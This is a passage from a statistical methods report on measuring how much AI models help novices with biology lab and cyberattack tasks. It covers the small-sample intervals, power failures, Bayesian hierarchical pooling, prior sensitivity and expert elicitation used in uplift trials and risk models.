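An arm with no successes still limits how high the true success rate can be. If the rate is p, the chance that all n people fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance is 5%. It is about 3/n, an approximation statisticians call the rule of three. No successes among 76 people would give a bound of about 3.9%. With five people, the size of each arm at Los Alamos, the rule gives 60% and the exact calculation gives 45%, so the exact calculation is better for very small arms.

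Comparing the arms is harder. Suppose that 4 of 77 people had succeeded with the models and none of the 76 without them. The log-ratio formula would then contain 1/0 and be undefined. A common fix is to add half a success and half a failure to each arm, which makes the ratio 8.9, with an interval of 0.49 to 162. Adding a tenth instead of a half makes the ratio 40. The estimate depends mostly on an arbitrary constant, so reporting it as a finding is misleading.

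The better methods do produce intervals, but they lead to different conclusions. Koopman's interval for the ratio runs from about 1.05 to infinity, which excludes "no effect". Newcombe's interval for the difference runs from −0.6 to +12.6 points, which includes it. A team that picked its method after seeing these data could choose whether to report uplift. It should name the method in advance and, if the two scales lead to different conclusions, describe the result as borderline.

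### Why the team changed its test

The team had registered a two-proportion z-test for the trial, which relies on the same normal approximation as the Wald interval. When few participants succeeded, the team switched to Fisher's exact test, and it committed to the switch before learning which arm each participant had been in.

Fisher's test counts the possible random assignments instead of relying on a bell curve. If the models made no difference to anyone, the nine people who succeeded would have succeeded in either arm, and only the random assignment decided how many of them had the models. Four or more of the nine would land in the treatment arm in 75.9% of the possible assignments, which matches the published P value of 0.759.

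The z-test would have led to the same conclusion here, with a P value of 0.64. But it would have been misleading if seven of the nine successes had been in the treatment arm. It would then have given a P value of 0.045, which is significant at the usual 5% level, while the exact probability of a split at least that lopsided is 8.7%.

Fisher's exact test can be much stricter than its nominal 5% when few participants succeed, which makes it more likely to miss a real effect. With nine successes in total, the result is significant only if eight or nine came from participants who had the models, and chance alone produces one of these two splits 1.8% of the time. Even the eight-to-one split requires a success rate nearly 8 times as high with the models as without them.

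The test was also one-sided, checking only for evidence that the models help. A safety team with a threshold of 2 most needs evidence that they help less than that. Koopman's method can test a ratio of 2 directly, and the one-sided P value is about 0.07. The matching 95% upper bound on the ratio is 2.2, so these data do not quite exclude a doubling.

### How the trial lost its power

Power is the probability that a trial will give a significant result if an effect of a stated size is real. The designers calculated that they needed about 75 people per arm for 90% power, assuming that 18.8% would succeed without the models and 40.4% with them. They based those rates on pilot simulations of each core task.

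The simulations used a control success rate of 53% for growing cells, close to the actual 55%. The assumed rates were much too high for assembling DNA (58.5%, against an actual 18%) and producing the virus (42%, against an actual 12%). Because the primary outcome required all three, these two overestimates made the expected control rate 18.8%, when the actual rate was 6.6%.

Hong and colleagues recalculated the trial's power with the actual control rate and found 36% for an odds ratio of 2 and 73% for an odds ratio of 3. The original plan assumed an odds ratio of 2.9, so the trial would have had a good chance of missing even an effect as large as the designers hoped for. The published power figures may also be too high. Adding up the probabilities of every possible result gives Fisher's exact test about 24% power for an odds ratio of 2 and 59% for 3, which suggests that the team's calculation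 assumed a less strict test.

Once the results are in, the interval is more useful than the power, because it shows which effects the data actually leave open.

### Planning for width

If the study had gone to plan, with 18.8% and 40.4% succeeding in the two groups, the ratio would have been 2.15 and its interval roughly 1.2 to 3.7. The result would have been significant, but a developer whose threshold was 2 would still not have known whether the model had crossed it, because planning for significance requires only enough participants to tell an assumed effect from zero.

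Planning for width starts from how precisely the developer needs to know the uplift, whatever it turns out to be. If the interval should run from the estimate divided by F to the estimate multiplied by F, the log-ratio formula gives the number of people per arm:

n = (1.96/ln F)² × [(1 − p₁)/p₁ + (1 − p₂)/p₂]

Here p₁ and p₂ are the success rates in the two arms. The next table assumes a 6% success rate without the model, and its last three rows also assume 6% with it.

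| Goal | People per arm |
|---|---|
| 90% power to detect a doubling, by a one-sided z-test | 390 |
| Interval from half the estimate to twice the estimate | 250 |
| Interval from two thirds of the estimate to 1.5 times | 730 |
| Upper end below 2 in 90% of trials, if the model has no effect | 690 |

With the 250 people per arm in the second row, a trial of a model that has no effect will still give an estimate above 1 about half the time, and the upper end of the interval will then be above 2. A developer who wants to be able to show that a harmless model is harmless needs the number of people per arm in the last row, which is nine times the number in the real trial.

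All these figures depend on a guess at the success rate, and a wrong guess caused the original problem. Setting a target number of successes instead avoids some of that risk. A factor of 2 needs about 30 successes across both arms and a factor of 1.5 needs about 90, almost regardless of how rare success is. Medical researchers who study rare outcomes often run a trial until a set number of events have occurred, and an uplift trial could similarly recruit in batches until it reached its target. The organisers would watch only the combined total, so that they could not stop when the difference between the arms suited them.

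The METR post puts the cost of the trial at $1.9 million, or about $12,400 per participant. At that rate, 500 people would cost $6.2 million and 1,380 people about $17 million, though a repeat trial would save on design. The post argues that staffing is a bigger obstacle than money, since four people worked on the trial for more than a year. It calls for such trials about every six months, to check whether the faster benchmark tests can still be trusted. That schedule may be realistic for trials of the present size, but the results of several trials will have to be combined to settle whether uplift is above or below 2.

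### Later trials

*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a review from September 2026, still relies on this trial for its evidence on laboratory uplift, although the models in the trial were more than a year old by then.

In cyber security, the UK's AI Security Institute commissioned a randomized trial of similar size. RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* describes 157 participants who attempted cyber security challenges between September 2025 and January 2026, and focuses on attackers below expert level. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) summarise the result in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* as statistically insignificant uplift, and add that participants almost never solved the harder challenges even with AI. This is the same problem as in the Active Site trial. If nobody in an arm of 78 solves a challenge,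 the true success rate could still be almost 4%, and a developer can't tell from "insignificant" alone whether the trial rules out a doubling.

Sperisen and colleagues later compared AI agents from April 2026 with human performance and concluded that such agents make offensive cyber skills much more widely available. This newer evidence of what AI can do is a good reason not to apply the earlier trial's results to current systems. But it compares agents with people, so we can't use it to compute an interval for how much a person gains from using an agent.

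The largest of the later studies avoids the problem of rare successes by using ratings. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, tested an unnamed pre-release model at Amazon with 527 people who had limited scientific training. Participants wrote plans for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks, which nobody carried out, and experts scored the plans without knowing who had used the model. One group planned with the model from the start, another planned without it, and a third planned without it on the first day and revised with it on the second.

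Ratings give every participant a score, so each domain yields usable data from groups of 35 to 49 people, but the scores are experts' guesses about whether a plan would work. The revision result also lacks a control group that revised its plans on the second day without the model, so the improvement includes whatever people would have gained from another day's work.

To count as material uplift, a difference had to be statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons and equal at least 10% of the rating scale, for both new and revised plans. Only the radiological domain met these criteria, and Amazon added safeguards and retested before release.

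Requiring a minimum effect size is better than relying on significance alone, but the rule applies the minimum, 10% of the scale, to the estimate and not to the interval. A study that finds a gain of 11%, with an interval of 1% to 21%, passes even though the true gain could be trivial. One that finds a gain of 9%, with an interval of −1% to 19%, fails even though the true gain could be almost twice the minimum. Missing a material gain is the worse error for a safety decision, and the correction for multiple comparisons makes it more likely by raising the evidence needed for each difference to count. A cross in the results table for the other three domains therefore means that the study did not confirm material uplift there. Showing that uplift was below 10% of the scale would require the whole interval to lie below 10%.

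## Combining tasks and prior knowledge in a Bayesian model

The Active Site trial recorded only nine successes on its main outcome, but the same 153 people had 279 successes on the five individual tasks. If access to AI helps people with one laboratory task, it probably helps somewhat with similar tasks, so each task's results carry some information about the others. A hierarchical model uses that information, a practice statisticians call borrowing strength. This can narrow an interval a great deal, but it requires assumptions about how similar the tasks are.

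### A model of people, tasks and access

Hong and colleagues describe their hierarchical model in words. A standard logistic model that fits the description is

log[pᵢⱼ / (1 − pᵢⱼ)] = aⱼ + sᵢ + (b + dⱼ) × xᵢ

Here pᵢⱼ is the probability that participant i completes task j, so the left side is the logarithm of the odds of success. The term aⱼ is high for easy tasks and low for hard ones, and sᵢ is the participant's skill relative to the average. The variable xᵢ is 1 for participants with AI access and 0 for everyone else, so the last term applies only to those with access. It adds b, the average effect of access across tasks, and dⱼ, the difference between the effect on task j and that average.

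The model is hierarchical because it treats the tasks as draws from a population of tasks and the participants as draws from a population of people. It assumes that aⱼ, sᵢ and dⱼ each follow a bell curve, and it estimates the spread of each curve from the data. The spread of dⱼ matters most for uplift because it determines how much we can learn about one task from another.

The analyst fits the model on the log-odds scale, then converts the results into success rates and risk ratios, because odds ratios can be much larger than risk ratios when success is common.

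The model includes a skill term because the same people attempted all five tasks. If success on one task were unrelated to success on another, the trial's success rates for the three core tasks would imply that only two or three people passed all three, but nine did. This is partly because participants had to keep cells alive before they could attempt virus production, and partly because people who are good at one task tend to be good at others. Treating the 765 results (153 people times five tasks) as independent would overstate how much evidence they contain. *LearnLM* (2024), an evaluation of Google's AI tutor, used hierarchical regressions for the same reason, since each participant had tried and rated several systems.

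### Partial pooling

An analyst could estimate the effect of access separately for each task, or assume that it is the same for all tasks. Separate estimates are noisy, while a single estimate (complete pooling) hides any real differences. Partial pooling is a compromise that moves each task's estimate towards the average, and moves it further when the task has less data. *Stein's Paradox and What Partial Pooling Can Do For You* (2019) explains the advantage with a classic example by Bradley Efron and Carl Morris, in which partial pooling estimates baseball players' batting averages better than each player's own average does.

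A simplified calculation illustrates this with the trial's data. It ignores the overlap in participants and assumes that dⱼ has a standard deviation of 0.4. The weight on a task's own result is then 0.4² / (0.4² + SE²), where SE is the standard error of the task's log odds ratio. The rest of the weight goes to the average across tasks, an odds ratio of about 1.39.

| Task | Odds ratio from the task alone | Weight on the task's own result | Odds ratio after partial pooling |
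|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring liquids | 1.30 | 50% | 1.34 |
| Growing cells | 1.79 | 58% | 1.61 |
| Assembling DNA | 0.82 | 46% | 1.09 |
| Producing virus | 1.65 | 43% | 1.50 |
| Measuring RNA | 1.65 | 31% | 1.46 |

The estimate for assembling DNA changes the most. Its result alone suggests that AI access slightly hurt performance, but the other four tasks all suggest that it helped, so the model treats much of the difference as chance. If the spread of effects across tasks were zero, every task would have the same odds ratio, about 1.40, while with a very large spread each task would keep its own estimate.

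This compromise is reasonable only if there is no prior reason to expect one task to differ from the others. But Hong and colleagues report that participants struggled to get correct DNA sequences from the models, while they readily got step-by-step instructions for growing cells. For someone who expected this difference, the cell result should raise the DNA estimate less.

### The trial's two pooled estimates

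Hong and colleagues used their model to estimate two quantities, which are easy to confuse with each other and with the raw result.

| Quantity | Risk ratio | 95% interval | Probability that the ratio exceeds 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks, from the nine successes alone | 0.79 | 0.24 to 2.62 (confidence) | Not defined |
| All three core tasks, from the pooled model | 1.32 | 0.69 to 2.35 (credible) | 77.8% |
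| A hypothetical new task, from the pooled model | 1.42 | 0.74 to 2.62 (credible) | 85.5% |

The pooled estimate for the core tasks is above 1, although slightly fewer people completed all three with AI (four) than without it (five). This is because the treatment arm did better at growing cells and producing virus, and because the model attributes most of the difference in completions to chance. The interval is about half as wide as the raw one on a logarithmic scale. A trial that relied only on core-task completions would need about 40 successes, instead of nine, to get an interval that narrow.

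The estimate for a new task is broader than the core estimate. It predicts how much AI access would help people outside the trial with a single untested task of the same general kind. Its interval does not include the chance variation that would also affect the results of a new trial.

In the table, the confidence interval for the core tasks and the credible interval for a new task have the same upper end, 2.62, by coincidence. Only the credible interval, if it is equal-tailed, implies a 2.5% probability of a value above it.

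Hong and colleagues also fitted a separate model of partial progress for each task except measuring liquids, to estimate whether people with AI were more likely to reach a later step. The probability that AI access helped ranged from 80.9% to 96.4%, depending on the task. The treatment arm was ahead at 21 of 22 steps and behind only at the last step of DNA assembly, the step that counts as completing the task. The results at different steps of a task are not independent evidence, because anyone who reaches a late step must first have passed the earlier ones.

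### A bell curve for later calculations

Later examples need the whole probability distribution for a new task, not just the ends of its interval. A bell curve for the logarithm of the risk ratio gives a close approximation. Its mean is halfway between the logarithms of the two ends:

(ln 0.74 + ln 2.62) / 2 = (−0.301 + 0.963) / 2 = 0.331

A 95% interval under a bell curve is 3.92 standard deviations wide, so the standard deviation is

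(0.963 + 0.301) / 3.92 = 0.322

This approximation was calculated for this report and was not published by Hong and colleagues. It reproduces their interval by construction, since 0.331 ± 1.96 × 0.322 runs from −0.300 to 0.962, which converts back to ratios of 0.74 and 2.62. A better check is the probability that the ratio exceeds 1, which was not used in the calculation. A ratio of 1 lies 0.331/0.322, or 1.03, standard deviations below the mean, which puts 85% of the probability above it, close to the published figure of 85.5%.

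The curve fits the centre less exactly, with a median ratio of 1.39 and a mean of 1.47, compared with the published estimate of 1.42. The approximation is accurate enough for examples about decisions, but it gives little information about ratios far above 2.62, where a small difference in the curve's shape could change the probability severalfold.

### Why five tasks say little about a sixth

Predicting the effect on a new task requires an estimate of how much the effect varies between tasks, and five tasks provide very little information about that. Even if researchers knew the true effect on each of five tasks exactly, a 95% confidence interval for the standard deviation across the wider population of tasks would run from 0.6 to 2.9 times the standard deviation they observed. With 50 tasks, it would run from 0.84 to 1.25 times.

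In practice researchers know the five effects only roughly. The trial's odds ratios differ by less than chance alone would usually produce, so the simplest estimate of the spread is zero, which would mean that access has the same effect on every task. But a standard calculation, again ignoring the overlap in participants, gives a 95% interval for the spread that reaches about 0.8. With a spread that large, access could triple the odds of success on one task and reduce them on another.

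The following table repeats the simplified calculation with three values that the data allow.

| Assumed spread | 95% range for the average odds ratio | 95% range for a new task's odds ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.97 to 2.0 | 0.97 to 2.0 |
| 0.4 | 0.83 to 2.3 | 0.54 to 3.6 |
| 0.8 | 0.62 to 3.1 | 0.24 to 8.1 |

These are odds ratios, so we can't compare them directly with the published range of 0.74 to 2.62. But they show that the range for a new task depends mainly on how much the effect varies between tasks, which we can't estimate precisely from five tasks. A full Bayesian analysis averages over many possible values of this spread, and with so few tasks, the weight given to large values depends largely on the prior.

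Hong and colleagues say they used "weakly informative" priors, meant to keep each quantity within a reasonable range. The article does not list these priors, but it refers readers to public analysis code. The omission matters because a prior can be weak for the average effect and still strongly influence the spread. Utrecht University's *WAMBS BRMS Tutorial*, a checklist for the software that the trial's analysts used, tells users to test whether different priors for the variances change the result. This is probably the most important sensitivity check for uplift on a new task.

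The organisers chose the five tasks to represent one workflow, not as a random sample of laboratory work, and simplified some of them. Participants could choose what to work on, some tasks became available later than others, and virus production required earlier success with cells. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that they therefore can't cleanly separate the effect of AI on a single task from differences in difficulty, timing and access, a problem that also affects the pooled model.

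### Nine successes under three priors

A prior's influence is easiest to see without pooling. For the core outcome, the logarithm of the observed risk ratio is −0.236, with a standard error of 0.65. If the prior for the log ratio is also a bell curve, the posterior mean is an average of the prior mean and the observed value, each weighted by its precision. Precision is one divided by the squared standard deviation for the prior, and one divided by the squared standard error for the observed value.

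A flat prior treats every value of the log ratio as equally plausible. A sceptical prior assumes that AI probably makes little difference. It centres the ratio on 1, with a 95% chance that it lies between 0.5 and 2, which corresponds to a standard deviation of 0.354 on the log scale. An optimistic prior assumes that AI helps. It centres the ratio on 2.25, based on the forecast that 27% of novices would succeed with AI and 12% without it, and has the same standard deviation as the sceptical prior. Parry, Williams and colleagues' *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* describes the people surveyed before the trial: 30 superforecasters, who have strong records of prediction, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virology experts.

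The data have a precision of 1/0.65², or about 2.4, and the sceptical prior has a precision of 1/0.354², or 8.0. The posterior mean is (2.4 × −0.236 + 8.0 × 0) / 10.4, or about −0.054, which corresponds to a ratio of 0.95. The posterior standard deviation is 1/√10.4, or 0.31.

| Prior | Posterior median ratio | 95% credible interval | Probability above 1 | Probability above 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
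| Flat | 0.79 | 0.22 to 2.83 | 36% | 8% |
| Sceptical | 0.95 | 0.52 to 1.74 | 43% | 1% |
| Optimistic | 1.77 | 0.96 to 3.26 | 97% | 35% |

The probability that AI access at least doubles the success rate ranges from 1% to 35%, although the data are the same in every row. More than three quarters of the weight behind the sceptical interval comes from the prior, which contains as much information as a trial with about 32 successes. So although the whole interval is below 2, it is weaker evidence that the models are safe than it appears.

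A sceptical prior is the cautious choice in medicine, because it protects patients from a drug that only seemed to work, but in a misuse evaluation it makes a dangerous model look safer. A developer who reports a sceptical analysis should therefore also report an optimistic one.

The flat prior on the log ratio also carries a strong assumption. It assigns the same probability to a ratio between 1,000 and 2,000 as to one between 1 and 2, which is implausible. The result also depends on the scale on which the prior is flat. A prior that is flat on each arm's success rate gives an interval of about 0.25 to 2.7. The difference is small here, but "we used a flat prior" is an incomplete description unless it includes the scale.

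The trial can't show that the optimistic prior was wrong, because about 8% of trials with this much sampling error would produce a ratio of 0.79 or lower even if that prior were correct. With ten times as many people and the same success rates, the sceptical prior would give a ratio of 0.84 (0.59 to 1.19) and the optimistic one 1.03 (0.73 to 1.46). Both intervals would exclude a doubling, so the choice between the priors would hardly matter for a threshold of 2.

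### Can an analyst manufacture a narrow range?

Critics are right that a Bayesian analyst can get a narrow range simply by assuming one. Suppose an analyst starts with a prior that puts 95% of the probability between 0.8 and 1.25. After adding the trial's nine successes, the analyst would report an interval of 0.80 to 1.24. The data have barely changed the interval, but a reader who sees only the final result would think the trial was very precise.

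A hierarchical model can have the same effect less visibly, through a prior that favors a small spread between tasks. Analysts have more room for this when they choose the model after seeing the results. Hong and colleagues describe their pooled analysis as post hoc. They probably did not choose it to make AI look safe, since it raised the best estimate for the core tasks from 0.79 to 1.32. But it also lowered the upper end of the interval, the end that matters for a safety threshold, from 2.62 to 2.35.

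Defenders of Bayesian methods reply that every analysis makes assumptions and that priors at least make some of them explicit. *Multilevel Models*, a tutorial that draws on Richard McElreath's statistics textbook, says that multilevel regression "deserves to be the default approach". This claim is persuasive for data with many groups, but with five tasks, the case for the method depends on how the analyst limits and reveals the influence of the assumptions.

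The best protection is for a team to register the equation, every prior and the rule for choosing between models before it sees the results. The method allows this, and a future trial could use the Active Site analysis as its template. Reporting the result under several priors also helps, as long as the priors represent views people actually hold and at least one is unfavorable to the developer.

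Analysts can also compare models by how well they predict data. Hong and colleagues compared four models using leave-one-out cross-validation, which scores how well a model predicts each result when fitted to all the others. Scores closer to zero are better.

| Model | Score with partial pooling across tasks | Score with separate task effects |
|---|---|---|
| With participant skill | −309.0 | −310.8 |
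| Without participant skill | −362.7 | −364.9 |

The comparison strongly supports including participant skill, which improves the score by about 54 points, but it provides almost no evidence for or against pooling. The chosen model scores only 1.8 points better than the version with separate task effects, which means it gave each actual outcome a probability about 0.2% higher on average. Hong and colleagues found that all four models gave broadly consistent pooled estimates but differed on individual tasks. The agreement is reassuring about the average effect, but cross-validation on five tasks can't test a prediction about a sixth.

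Some analysts prefer not to use priors. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026), which presents a statistics package for small AI evaluations, takes a frequentist approach, the one behind confidence intervals. It concedes that one of the interval methods it recommends is evidence in favor of Bayesian methods, and it argues that reporting no uncertainty at all is a far greater danger. There is little reason to choose between the two approaches in an uplift trial, since the report can include both intervals. The pre-specified confidence interval shows what the main outcome can establish by itself, and the pooled credible interval shows how much the other tasks and the assumptions add.

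### The same method for model test results

The UK's AI Security Institute applies hierarchical models to benchmark results. Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025) present the method and a software package for it in *HiBayES*. They designed it partly for evaluations with fewer than 20 data points, which are common because complex tests can be expensive to run. Solving a single task often costs hundreds of dollars, according to the institute's summary, UK AISI's *HiBayES*.

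Pooling results across tests predates current AI models. *Statistical comparison of classifiers through Bayesian hierarchical modelling* (Corani, Benavoli and colleagues, 2016) compared pairs of machine-learning systems across many datasets. Its model estimated the probability that two systems were practically equivalent, which is closer to what a safety team wants to know than whether a difference is statistically significant.

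HiBayES groups repeated attempts by question and questions by subject area, and several AI models may answer the same questions. A conventional analysis averages the attempts and then compares the averages, which discards information about how much the results vary at each level. The hierarchical model keeps these levels separate, much as the Active Site model separates people from tasks.

UK AISI describes three demonstrations: one AI model across several benchmarks, two across several subject areas, and four on GAIA, a benchmark of multi-step tasks. Many GAIA tasks were either always solved or never solved. An ordinary binomial model, in which tasks of the same difficulty share one success rate, fits such data poorly. A version that allowed more variation in success rates fitted better. In the comparison of two AI models, the hierarchical analysis found differences similar to those from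 conventional tests, so its main benefit there was a better description of the uncertainty.

Comparing the intervals in these demonstrations with the trial's requires care, because the demonstrations use highest-density intervals, the shortest intervals that hold 95% of the probability. For the bell-curve approximation above, the highest-density interval for the risk ratio runs from 0.65 to 2.43, while the equal-tailed interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62. The upper end of the highest-density interval looks safer only because it leaves 4% of the probability above it instead of 2.5%.

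The analyst still has to choose the statistical model. *HiBayES*, the software's documentation, says to use the package only after exploring the data and proposing candidate models. *Getting Started*, the installation guide, warns that the package is still in development and that users should expect bugs.

HiBayES measures what an AI model can do, not how much it adds to a person's ability. UK AISI suggests that the framework could one day predict the results of human uplift studies from automated benchmarks. This would require many pairs of benchmark results and uplift trials, because each trial would count as a single data point for the relationship between them. There would then be too few trials, just as there were too few tasks in the Active Site analysis.

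## Widening the range for what the trial did not test

The confidence interval around Active Site's result covers sampling error, the luck of testing these 153 novices rather than others. The pooled range of 0.74 to 2.62 also allows for differences between similar tasks. Neither range covers conditions that nobody tested. Recruiting 100,000 novices would have narrowed the interval almost to a point, but the result would still have described mid-2025 models, eight weeks of work and a laboratory that somebody else had equipped. A developer usually needs to know about untested conditions, because the model it is deciding about is newer than the ones in the trial.

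Hong and colleagues warn that their result may not be a suitable estimate of "worst-case frontier risk". A co-author, writing about the trial for METR, adds that nobody yet knows whether such trials overestimate or underestimate the effect of AI on real laboratory work.

### Which way each omission pushes

The directions in this table are judgements, and some are much safer than others.

| Not covered by the trial | Success rate with AI | Risk ratio |
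|---|---|---|
| Newer models | Up | Up |
| Better prompting and added tools | Up | Up |
| More skilled or motivated people | Up | Unclear |
| More time | Up | Unclear |
| Obtaining materials, setting up, joining the steps together | Down | Unclear |
| Safeguards switched on | Down | Down |

Newer models are the clearest example of what the trial did not test. According to METR, four frontier models came out while the trial was running. Hong and colleagues also mention newer biology-specific systems that make fewer errors with DNA sequences, and those errors were a main obstacle in the DNA assembly task.

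Better use of the models would probably have an effect in the same direction. In the treatment arm, 40% of participants never uploaded an image, although a photograph of a failed experiment might have helped the model to diagnose it. One researcher whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed expected a complete beginner to gain little from AI at first and perhaps much more after six months of practice. The trial offers only weak support for this. Heavier users of the models had somewhat better odds of growing cells successfully (odds ratio 1.39, 95% range 0.71 to 2.73). Hong and colleagues take this as evidence against a simple link between use and success, but the range is too wide to rule out a strong link.

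The effects of skill and motivation are harder to predict. Trained people may use the models better, but they also succeed more often unaided, so the ratio could move either way. The trial found no sign that earlier biology experience changed the effect of AI on participants' success in growing cells, but nearly all of them were novices, so it had little chance of detecting such a difference.

Extra time could even lower the ratio. People with the models succeeded at growing cells about six days earlier on average. If AI mainly makes people faster, a longer trial gives the control arm time to catch up. But the ratio could rise with more time if AI enables people to do something they would never have worked out alone.

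The trial also supplied the equipment and materials, and participants never had to join the separate tasks into one continuous project. Each missing step would lower the success rate in both arms, but the ratio between them would rise only if the models helped with the missing steps too. Another interviewed researcher pointed out that finding no uplift on one pathway does not rule out uplift on pathways that nobody studied. The choice of task alone can matter more than sampling error. The range for the accuracy ratio in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* is 2.4 to 5.3, which barely overlaps with the laboratory trial's pooled range.

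### From task success to harm

Even a perfect estimate of task uplift would not show how much more harm to expect. Parry and colleagues asked forecasters for the probability that a human-caused disease outbreak in 2028 would kill at least 100,000 people or cost at least $1 trillion. The median answer was 0.3%. It rose to 0.7% when the forecasters were asked to suppose that a repeat of the trial had found success rates of 25% with AI and 5% without it. A fivefold uplift on the task therefore little more than doubled the median forecast. One likely reason is that human-caused outbreaks include laboratory accidents, which have little to do with novices using chatbots.

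In a separate survey of 46 specialists, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* found that the median estimate of the annual risk of an epidemic with 100,000 deaths was also 0.3%. The median estimate rose to 1.5% if models reached several hypothetical capabilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test.

Individual forecasts vary more than the medians do. In the survey by Parry and colleagues, the middle half of the forecasts for 2028 ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold spread. The upper end of the trial's pooled range is only 3.5 times the lower end. If a developer multiplied the two ranges and reported only a single range for harm, nearly all of its width would come from disagreement about the baseline, so task uplift needs its own range.

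### Asking experts for a range

No trial has measured most of these effects, so evaluators ask experts to estimate them. The question has to define the quantity as exactly as a trial defines its estimand. "How much better are newer models?" is too vague, but a future trial could check the answer to "By what factor would the risk ratio change if the same trial used this year's models?"

The expert then gives quantiles, values that the quantity has a stated probability of falling below. The 5th and 95th percentiles bound a 90% range. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) uses a variant called the IDEA protocol (Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate). Each expert gives a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value, a best guess, and their confidence that the truth lies between the two ends. Letting experts set their own confidence level is supposed to reduce overconfidence,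 but the analyst then has to convert the ranges to a common level. If an expert is 80% confident that a factor lies between 1 and 2, fitting a bell curve on the logarithmic scale gives a 95% range of about 0.8 to 2.4.

The Delphi method comes next. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) lists its core principles as repeated rounds, anonymised feedback and controlled interaction. The experts answer separately, see one another's answers and reasons without names, discuss the differences, and answer again. Anonymity makes it easier to disagree with a senior colleague, and the discussion exposes misread questions. The method won't remove an error that all the experts share. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) gives the example of experts who overestimate a risk because of a recent, well-publicised failure.

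The analyst then has to combine the answers, and there are two common ways to do it. Suppose two experts estimate the factor for newer models. The first gives a 90% range of 0.9 to 1.6, and the second gives 1.4 to 2.5.

Averaging probabilities means averaging, at each possible value, the two experts' probabilities that the factor is below it. The first expert gives a 5% probability to values below 0.9 and the second gives almost none, so the average is 2.5%. The average is also 2.5% for values above 2.5, so the combined 95% range is 0.9 to 2.5. Averaging quantiles means taking the midpoint of the lower ends of the two experts' ranges and the midpoint of the upper ends. On the logarithmic scale, this gives a 90% range of 1.1 to 2.0 and a 95% range of about 1.1 to 2.1.

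Only averaging the experts' probabilities leaves open the possibility that newer models make no difference. Averaging their quantiles gives a range about as wide as the typical expert's, however much the experts disagree. Averaging probabilities preserves the disagreement, but the ranges tend to be too wide when each expert is well calibrated alone. It still seems the better default for a safety decision, because disagreement between experts is evidence that the answer is uncertain.

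Calibration is the match between an expert's stated confidence and how often they are right. To check it, the analyst asks questions whose answers the analyst knows but the experts don't, and counts how many of each expert's ranges contain the truth. Some protocols then give more weight to experts who did well, which *Scalable Delphi* traces to Roger Cooke's work in 1991. The check needs many questions, because an expert whose 90% ranges contain the truth only 70% of the time still has a 38% chance of getting at least eight out of ten right. Uplift research has few suitable questions, and the best ones come from trials that have finished but not yet been published.

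### Nine experts on ransomware

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) applied these steps to cybercrime in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. They modelled nine kinds of attack, and in each model the expected yearly damage is the product of the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the probability that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from a success. The team approached 43 cyber security experts, and nine agreed to estimate these quantities for one scenario, ransomware attacks on smaller companies.

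The experts had to turn benchmark results into estimates of uplift. The team took tasks from two benchmarks, Cybench (40 hacking-competition puzzles) and BountyBench (40 real software vulnerabilities), and ranked them by difficulty. The attack has several stages, each with its own probability of success, so there were ten quantities to estimate. For each quantity, experts took five tasks of increasing difficulty and, for each task, estimated what the quantity would be if attackers had an AI system that could solve that task and all the easier ones. Each expert gave 50 ranges in the IDEA format, then gave them all again after an online workshop run by superforecasters. Comparing the answers with a baseline in which AI gives attackers no real help produces a range for uplift.

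The team ran these ranges through the model using Monte Carlo simulation, which replaces a difficult calculation with many random draws. They first fitted a curve to each range. In each run, the computer picked one expert at random, drew a value for each quantity from that expert's curves, and multiplied the values to get a yearly loss. Many runs together gave a distribution of losses. Because each expert was equally likely to be picked, this amounts to averaging the experts' probabilities.

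Each draw used a single expert for all four factors. If the computer had chosen an expert afresh for each factor, most of the disagreement between experts would have cancelled out. Suppose one expert places all four factors 1.5 times above a middle value and another places them 1.5 times below it. Multiplying the factors gives totals about five times above and five times below the middle. With a fresh choice for each factor, only one draw in eight would reach one extreme or the other.

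Murray and colleagues also tested whether experts gave wider ranges when their best guesses were further from everyone else's, since that distance is a reason to be less certain. For each expert, they calculated the rank correlation between the width of a range and the distance of its best guess from the group average. A correlation of 1 would mean that the widest ranges always went with the most unusual guesses, and 0 would mean no relationship. The correlations ran from 0.08 to 0.8, with a mean of 0.38, so some experts adjusted their ranges for disagreement and others barely did.

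This tests consistency with the group. The team says it does not measure accuracy, since every expert might be far from the truth. Before the Active Site trial, for example, the median forecast for novices with AI was five times too high, so someone with a narrow range around that median would have looked consistent while being badly wrong.

Two experts also made simpler errors. One gave a value a third of the no-AI baseline, apparently having overlooked it, and the other gave the same answer for all five difficulty levels. A reviewer can catch such errors only if the individual answers are available.

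For the other eight scenarios, the team used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to simulate five experts with different backgrounds. In the ransomware scenario, where a comparison was possible, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average, but their estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower. The simulated experts also disagreed less with one another. This could reflect knowledge, but five versions of one model may also share its blind spots. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) reports that workshop participants worried that nobody had validated simulated experts but still wanted to test them, because people who understand both AI and a particular risk are scarce and expensive.

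Ranges that are too narrow can also distort the mean. In two scenarios, the model gave a lower expected loss with current AI than with none. The team attributes this partly to the simulated experts' belief that AI tools would hinder attackers, and partly to ranges that were narrower and more symmetrical than those in the baseline. The mean of a distribution with a long upper tail depends heavily on that tail. In a lognormal distribution, halving the standard deviation of the logarithm from 1 to 0.5 lowers the mean by 31% even if the median stays the same, so an overconfident expert can make AI appear to reduce crime.

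Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures for decisions. The error bars in their charts cover the middle 50% of the simulated results, and the mean of the human experts' distribution lies above that range.

### Forecasts of the laboratory trial

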